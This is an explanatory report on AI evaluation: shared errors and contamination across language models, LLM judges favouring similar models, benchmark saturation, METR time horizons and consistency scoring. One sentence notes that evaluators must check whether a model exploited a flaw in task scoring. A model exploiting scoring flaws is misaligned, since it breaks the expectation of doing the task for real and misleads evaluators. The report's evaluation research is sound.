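Calibration on older models goes wrong when a new model is too different from them. Evaluation is also harder when models are too similar, and they are likely to be, because developers train on many of the same web pages and sometimes on text that other models wrote.

Overlapping training can affect a model-agnostic test in three ways. Contamination raises scores because a model can recall answers it saw in training. Shared errors make models poor checks on each other because a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Similarity can hide differences between models. If two models give the same answer to 95 of 100 exam questions, only five questions distinguish them, even if they behave very differently on work the exam doesn't cover.

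Contamination is hard to see in an average score. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about real events, some from before the models' training ended and some from after. The average error of the four Claude models barely changed between the two periods, though it should have been much higher for the later events if the models had mostly been recalling outcomes. But heavily traded events were no harder to forecast than obscure ones in the earlier period and became harder in the later one, which suggests the models had remembered some famous outcomes.

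### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random errors would match one time in three, because each question had three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random errors.

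Models from the same company agreed more often, but this mattered less than accuracy. On HELM, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation raised it by about 5. The most accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

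One in three is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages, includes questions where one wrong option is a literal reading of a phrase. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the literal option 59% of the time. If two models made their errors independently at that rate and split the rest evenly between the other two wrong options, they would match about 43% of the time (0.59² + 2 × 0.205²). Tempting options could therefore account for part of the 60% on HELM, though probably not all of it.

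More recent models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is higher than predicted. Pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate how often all the models fail at once, and voting or choosing among their answers can't help when they do.

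### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because they are both right. To separate this from real similarity, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so a confident answer and a near guess don't count as the same. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show:

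expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on right answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If both are 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.65, and the similarity is 0.42. If both are 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.33 and the similarity rises to 0.70. The same agreement is stronger evidence of similarity in the weaker pair because those models have fewer right answers to agree on.

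Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

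Across the judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from a different model family, as Carro and colleagues recommend, therefore removes only part of the bias.

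The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Excluding comparisons between models from the same developer reduces the effect of companies training one of their models on another's output, but it can't rule out training on a competitor's output.

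### Two graders who are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose an evaluator asks two graders to mark the same answers and investigates only when they disagree. If both are wrong, nobody notices. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the graders' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each grader is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If their errors correlate at 0.25, the second term adds 0.25 × 0.09, and both are wrong in 3.25% of cases. In a set of 1,000 answers, the first grader makes 100 mistakes. An independent second grader would expose 90 of them by disagreeing, while the correlated one would expose only 67 or 68.

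Making the graders more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Reducing the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the rate at which both graders are wrong from 3.25% to 2.35%. Halving both graders' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.25 lowers that rate to about 1.4%.

This matches what Gorbett and colleagues found in 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They had pairs of models classify statements as true or false, and compared the models' answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Models can reach the same answer by different internal routes, so the probes might have revealed more independence between models than their answers did. The researchers adjusted the comparison so that answers and probes accepted the same number of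 statements as true.

With one type of probe, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the models' answers. Errors correlated at 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers, so reading internal states had not made the errors more independent. The comparison also somewhat favoured the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not.

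### How much of this comes from training data

Experiments with small models show that shared data can cause shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compared small classifiers trained on the same census records with others trained on separate records from the same source. Sharing the records increased shared failures, especially when the datasets were small, without changing accuracy.

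In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data image classifiers shared with one another, from none to all, and did the same with very small language models. More overlap generally made the models more similar internally. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers on identical images to sort them by shape, colour or digit. Models became more similar when their tasks had more in common. Two models could therefore become similar because developers build them for the same purposes, even if their training data differed.

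Internal similarity is indirect evidence of shared errors, though. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised models had an average internal similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for trained models, so some similarity evidently comes from the architecture.

The first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, seems to matter more than the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors, which models tend to write in the same way. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model then used some metaphors much more often than others, including comparisons of time to a river, even though these were not in the new examples. Adding one example of a common metaphor made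 it more common still, but the model began comparing time to a sandwich only after training on five to seven copies of an example that did so. How common a phrase was in the original text didn't by itself predict which metaphor the model would use most, and the study tested preferences for certain metaphors, which are not errors.

Errors can also spread through distillation, in which one model learns from another. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied classifiers for particle physics. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone, though it also avoided many more mistakes than it picked up. For language models, *ErrOPD* (2026) found that whether a student learned an error planted in its teacher depended on the training objective. Distillation may therefore explain some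 shared errors, but it doesn't spread every mistake.

Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share errors they didn't make. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the software records the same error for both. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 6.25% of the MMLU questions re-checked by people were flagged as faulty. The table shows what would happen if 5% of keys were wrong on a four-option test and the models' real errors were independent.

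| Questions each model really knows | Apparent agreement when both are "wrong" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 91% |

Wrong answer keys alone can therefore make better models seem to share more errors. They matter much less for weaker models, yet Kim and colleagues found agreement above the random baseline for 97.5% of model pairs on HELM and for every pair on the other leaderboard. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, model errors also correlated at 0.28 on carefully checked statements with almost no labelling mistakes. Wrong answer keys probably exaggerate the trend but don't explain all of it.

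It's hard to tell which failures are the models' errors and which come from faulty questions or answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. On another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No clinician reviewed these questions, so some keys may be right. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three suspicious science questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

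Judges can also share an error because their instructions are incomplete. If human raters follow an unwritten convention about what deserves full marks, every model given only the written criteria may make the same error.

Shared training data is therefore a real cause of shared errors, but these results don't show how much of the overlap in errors it explains. The experiments that isolate it use small models, and most measure something other than wrong answers. A better but extremely expensive test would train large models on separate data with the same methods, then on the same data with different methods, and compare their errors on questions that people had checked.

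### What follows for judges, scales and annotations

The earlier example of a judge that prefers the worse of two models is realistic. When Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers in place of the HELM answer key to judge other models, each judge overestimated models weaker than itself and underestimated stronger ones. The error was often larger for models related to the judge. Kim and colleagues advise evaluators to check each combination of judge and model against correct answers, because a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

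Newer judges have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text. Despite this difference in design, the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer 96% of the time on the errors it made most confidently, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

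Item response theory, when fitted to many models' answers, rates a question as difficult if most models miss it, whether the question requires more ability, touches on a common misconception or has a wrong answer key. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, the faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. Near-copies of a model can also count as separate test-takers, which gives their shared mistakes extra weight.

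The evidence on how much this distorts the scales is more reassuring than the results for judges. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would predict. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model. Ali linked the little that remained to the same model and two pairs of near-copies. This suggests that local independence may be a reasonable approximation if evaluators remove near-copies of models, though 24 models are too few to show that it always is.

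When models annotate data, as GPT-4o does in assigning ADeLe's demand levels, two models can agree on a wrong label. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded work. Evaluators who compared the models only with each other would have missed this difference. A constant difference wouldn't change how the models under test rank, but it would change what a pass mark or a demand level means.

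But models don't always agree. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), newer models from OpenAI and Google measured features of transcripts more consistently than older ones, partly because they had become better at counting. Both models' scores for evasive language still correlated at only about 0.1 with a traditional measure. Researchers who use models as annotators therefore have to consider that another model might give a different answer, and that agreement between two models wouldn't show that either was right.

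### Whether people, mixed panels or new questions help

Human labels are the most direct remedy because they can reveal a mistake that every model makes. But evaluators may still need many labels, given the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved. Human raters also make mistakes and disagree. On one set of learners' essays, a typical rater gave the same score as the average of the other raters only 51% of the time, though GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human score 14% of the time. Several raters per answer are better than one, especially if they record why they disagree.

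Mixed panels help much less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many similar judges the evaluator added, it could never exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. People weren't fully independent either, but panels of ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets.

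The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent judges predicted about 94% for the panel. On another dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Using one judge from each model family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

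Panels can still be useful despite these results. An evaluator without correct answers can't find out which judge is best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one. Chen also found that a varied group of models beat a group with similar errors when their accuracy was equal. But adding a weaker judge only because it comes from a different company can make the result worse. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

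A contradiction check can find some shared errors without labels. The evaluator asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent. It therefore gives only a minimum for shared error, and a low result doesn't prove that the models are reliable.

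Newly written questions are a good remedy for contamination, because a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training ended. But they don't make models' errors independent. In the forecasting study by Li, Li and Cong, the average correlation between models' errors rose from 0.42 for the earlier events to 0.62 for the later ones. These figures overstate how much the models share a flaw, because four of the six were versions of Claude and a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. Still, the figures provide no evidence that new questions reduce how much models share a flaw.

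Recent questions may also resemble old material. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested time-series forecasting models on data from after their training. A model that had probably trained on earlier Wikipedia traffic still seemed to have a modest advantage on later Wikipedia traffic. This is closer to training on the test task than to contamination, and using later data won't prevent it by itself. Evaluators would also need questions from subjects that training data covers poorly.

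### When similarity is useful

Similar models are easier to compare precisely. Suppose two models score 85% and 87% on the same 1,000 questions. If their results were independent, the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.0 points, and the evaluator couldn't say which model was better. If their results correlated at 0.6, the margin would fall to about 1.9 points, just enough to separate them. The margin shrinks because questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the gap.

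Convergence among models may also keep a scale stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated the difficulty of questions twice, once from 99 early models and once from 606 more recent ones. The two sets correlated at 0.83, and noise would have limited even perfect agreement to about 0.97. The order of difficulty had changed surprisingly little between generations. Similarity also makes a new model's performance easier to predict, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos's forecasts showed.

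This stability is useful for tracking ordinary progress, but it could lower the score of a model that avoids a common mistake. Such a model would disagree with the judges on the questions they all get wrong, and with any answer key written by a model like them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well systems identify a word's intended meaning, shows how much a bad key can affect scores. Successive corrections to the key raised the scores of leading language models by ten points, while older systems gained barely one point from the researchers' own round of corrections. When a strong model disagrees with all the others, evaluators should have people check a sample of those questions before counting the disagreements as errors.

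## How fast tests stop telling models apart

As models give more of the same answers, their scores converge and a benchmark becomes less useful for choosing between them. Researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet for almost a decade, but many language-model benchmarks stay useful for a much shorter time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of the benchmarks under two years old in their study had already saturated.

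### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped those that involved images or had unclear scoring or outdated leaderboards, added some from widely cited papers, and ended up with 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

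They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can statistically distinguish the top models and the scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and n is the number of items. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

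Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a benchmark with 400 items. The uncertainty is √(0.2104 / √400), or about 0.103, so R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high. With the same scores and 10,000 items, the uncertainty would be about 0.046, R would be 0.87 and the index would be 0.47, which is moderate.

An ordinary standard error would use n where this formula uses √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because some benchmarks have a few dozen items and others have hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. But two models then need a much larger gap in scores to count as different, because the index treats 10,000 items as if they were 100. By the usual calculation, a gap of 4 points on 10,000 items is nearly nine times its standard error, so the best model is almost certainly better than the fifth at that kind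 of question. With n in place of √n, the index would be about 0.05 for the smaller benchmark and almost zero for the larger one.

To test how much this choice matters, the researchers used n instead. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

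### What happened to the 60 benchmarks

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Some benchmarks would count as saturated even without the square root. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of six or seven of its 500 tasks. With a top score of about 81%, the index is 0.99, and it would still be 0.76 if every task counted in full. The same five models could still be told apart on a benchmark of science questions, where their scores were 9.1 points apart.

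Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those more than five years old. The average index rose only from 0.51 for the newest group to 0.60 for the oldest, and this trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. Age predicted saturation more consistently when the researchers accounted for other benchmark properties. The true effect of age may be larger, because they left out benchmarks without recent leaderboards, and people probably stop updating a leaderboard once its scores no longer mean much.

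Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula gives a larger benchmark a lower index even when the scores are identical. It is reasonable for the formula to include the number of items, since more items allow finer comparisons, but this means the result isn't separate evidence that large benchmarks last longer.

The study found, surprisingly, that private benchmarks, whose questions the public can't see, were about as saturated as public ones. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the protective effect of private tests among the myths it disproves. The claim is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four had saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. There is still good reason to expect secrecy to have a limited effect, since it stops models from memorising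 the answers but not from getting better at the task. Private tests are worth having to protect against contamination, whether or not they take longer to saturate.

Some other supposed safeguards against saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Expert-written questions looked more promising, because benchmarks that used them were less saturated than others of comparable age.

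### Models that level off below full marks

The index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it can't show whether models have mastered a task or are stuck at the same level. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and point out that it can end when developers find a better way to build models.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different types of task. In mathematics, the highly saturated benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that this gap exists because good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't specify, so no model could satisfy every reader. Unreliable grading could produce the same pattern. Harder writing prompts wouldn't fix either problem.

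A saturated benchmark can still be useful. If it validly tests a skill and every leading model scores close to 100%, the models have probably acquired that skill, and evaluators can keep the benchmark to check that the next model hasn't lost it. According to Akhtar and Reuel, the worst case is a flawed benchmark that saturates, because people may conclude that models have a capability they lack. They think this risk is especially high when regulations name particular benchmarks, since officials often can't update the list as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

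### A scale in human working time

METR's time horizon avoids a maximum score by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures, which we can write as

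P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task, a 73% chance on a 4-hour task and a 27% chance on a 16-hour task. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty, so a task's difficulty doesn't depend on how other models did.

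According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human completion times come mostly from paid professionals with about five years of experience on average. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 8 hours. The model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual 8-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

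The scale has no ceiling in principle, because a longer task is always possible, but evaluators run out of long tasks. If a model completes nearly everything in the collection, its curve falls to 50% only beyond the longest task, so evaluators have to extrapolate the horizon.

This happened to METR in 2026, even though it enlarged its task collection that January (METR, 2026). Only 31 of the tasks in the new collection were 8 hours or longer, and METR had human times for just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the new collection as nearly saturated. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

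METR then added longer and harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress.

The doubling time also shows how much time longer tasks buy:

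extra months = 3.6 × log₂(new length / current horizon)

If tasks are four times longer than the current horizon, the best models will complete half of them after two doublings, or about seven months. If tasks are ten times longer, this will take a year. With a horizon of 27 hours, tasks four times longer would take one person 108 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. If METR wanted 20 such tasks and timed three people on each, it would have to pay for 6,480 hours of work, more than three years for one full-time employee, even if nobody failed.

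### How even the time scale is

The time a task takes humans is an easy measure of difficulty to understand, but equal steps on that scale aren't necessarily equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time could hide a change in how fast models are really improving.

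The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under various assumptions about the human times, but that a consistent error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would equal more than four months of progress at the current rate. As with Epoch's index, the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's position.

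METR has also tried tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Tasks like this are far from saturated, but repeating them takes a lot of work because an expert has to read every attempt.

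### Tests that take days

METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. This should take about a day, but usually takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether a model exploited a flaw in the scoring. In May, METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Longer tasks make the delay worse. The Information's *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who expects that models will soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. Brown warned that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. Evaluators can run many tasks at once, but they can't speed up a single long task by adding computers if each step depends on the one before. If an agent needed a month to finish a task, more than a quarter of the current doubling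 time would pass before evaluators had their first result.

### Easy questions asked many times

An alternative is to ask easy questions and require the model to get them right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers tried each question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once.

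They then wrote variations of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture, and used the same kind of filter on those. The final test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The main score is stricter. It is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. The top five averaged 86% on it.

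Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six answers per question. If a model is right on c of the six, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With six right answers the chance is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 100% to 33%.

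Requiring 16 right answers in a row magnifies small differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that was right 99% of the time would succeed 85% of the time, and one that was right 98% of the time would succeed 72% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread, because models fail some questions every time and others never. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The score therefore reflects both unreliable answers and questions that a model can't do.

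### Whether consistency makes a test last longer

Consistency scoring helped separate the leaders. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra, in first place, and Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth, were 2.2 points apart, and their 95% intervals overlapped. Under the stricter consistency scoring, they were 11.9 points apart, at 92.4% and 80.5%, and their intervals no longer overlapped. The margins of error also grew, so the separation improved less than the gap in points did. If we treat the results as independent, the gap rose from about 1.9 to 3.0 times its standard error. The intervals for first and second place overlapped on both measures.

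The stricter test may not tell models apart for long. GPT-6 Astra failed it 16.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra 7.6%. If the failure rate fell by the same proportion twice more, it would be below 2%. Evaluators could then demand 50 or 100 correct answers in a row, but each step would cost more and depend more on the quality of the questions. If 1% of questions had a wrong answer key, about 4% of four-question families would be impossible to pass. Similarly, METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

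Kelly and colleagues removed 115 families after a quality audit. Another model reviewed the wrong answers and rated only 3% of them as possibly correct. But 15 of the 18 tested models failed the same version of one spatial question while mostly passing the other three versions. That version may expose a shared weakness or contain a flaw that the audit missed.

The models' ranking also depended on their reasoning settings. When the models were set to reason less before answering, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon stayed at about 86%. A company that wanted fast and cheap answers would therefore prefer Gemini 4 Neon, which had come third at full effort.

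The questions were chosen to make models fail, so these scores don't measure how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use. They do show that a test can separate leading models without being hard for people. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, a weakness that a harder mathematics exam wouldn't reveal.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedies are easier to compare side by side.

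| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or longer tasks | METR could again measure horizons above 16 hours | A fourfold increase in length buys about seven months |
| More items | Larger benchmarks were less saturated | The saturation index partly assumes this |
| Hidden items | No benefit found, but only four private benchmarks | They prevent memorisation, not improvement |
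| Regular renewal | A few examples, with no measured effect | It changes what the scores mean |
| Consistency scoring | A gap of 2.2 points became one of 11.9 | Faulty items and settings matter more |

Harder tasks are the only remedy that works after models have mastered everything in the old test. Adding more items of the same kind helps when there are still real differences to find, but it quickly becomes impractical near the top of the scale. To separate models that score 99.0% and 99.2%, an evaluator would need about 17,000 items if the results were independent. (Fewer would do if both models tended to miss the same ones.)

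Consistency scoring takes the least extra work to try, because evaluators who already run each item several times can calculate it from the answers they have. It works best alongside harder tasks, since it measures something users care about even when it doesn't change the ranking.

The evidence for regularly renewing tests is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend it, and mention Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to defeat current models. But their study used a single snapshot of each benchmark, so it couldn't test whether renewal works. Kelly and colleagues also want their exam refreshed continually, but they haven't yet shown that this would keep it useful.

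### What renewal does to comparisons over time

New tasks can change the apparent speed of progress even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The revision raises the implied growth in horizons from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

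METR still publishes the original series next to the current one, so readers can see the break. This is better than joining the two into a single line, which would make a change of tasks look like faster progress. Evaluators can also link the two sets of tasks by running old models on the new tasks, but only while those models are available.

### When the model disappears first

Sometimes a developer retires a model while the test is still useful. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in June and July 2026. Before they began the final evaluation, Google retired the model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the main results. An evaluator who didn't notice the redirect would have published the new model's scores under the old name.

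Studies with human participants are especially likely to be published after newer models have replaced the ones they tested, because recruiting people and analysing the results take months. By the time Bean, Payne and colleagues published their experiment on medical advice in 2025, developers had released stronger models than the ones the participants had used, including reasoning models. A hospital therefore shouldn't use the results to estimate how a current model would perform.

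The design is still useful because another team could give the same scenarios to new participants with a current model. They would also need a new control group, because people without a chatbot may search the web, and an ordinary search may now return AI-written advice. The most durable result is probably the gap between how well the models did alone and how well people did with their help, which gives later researchers a specific failure to look for.
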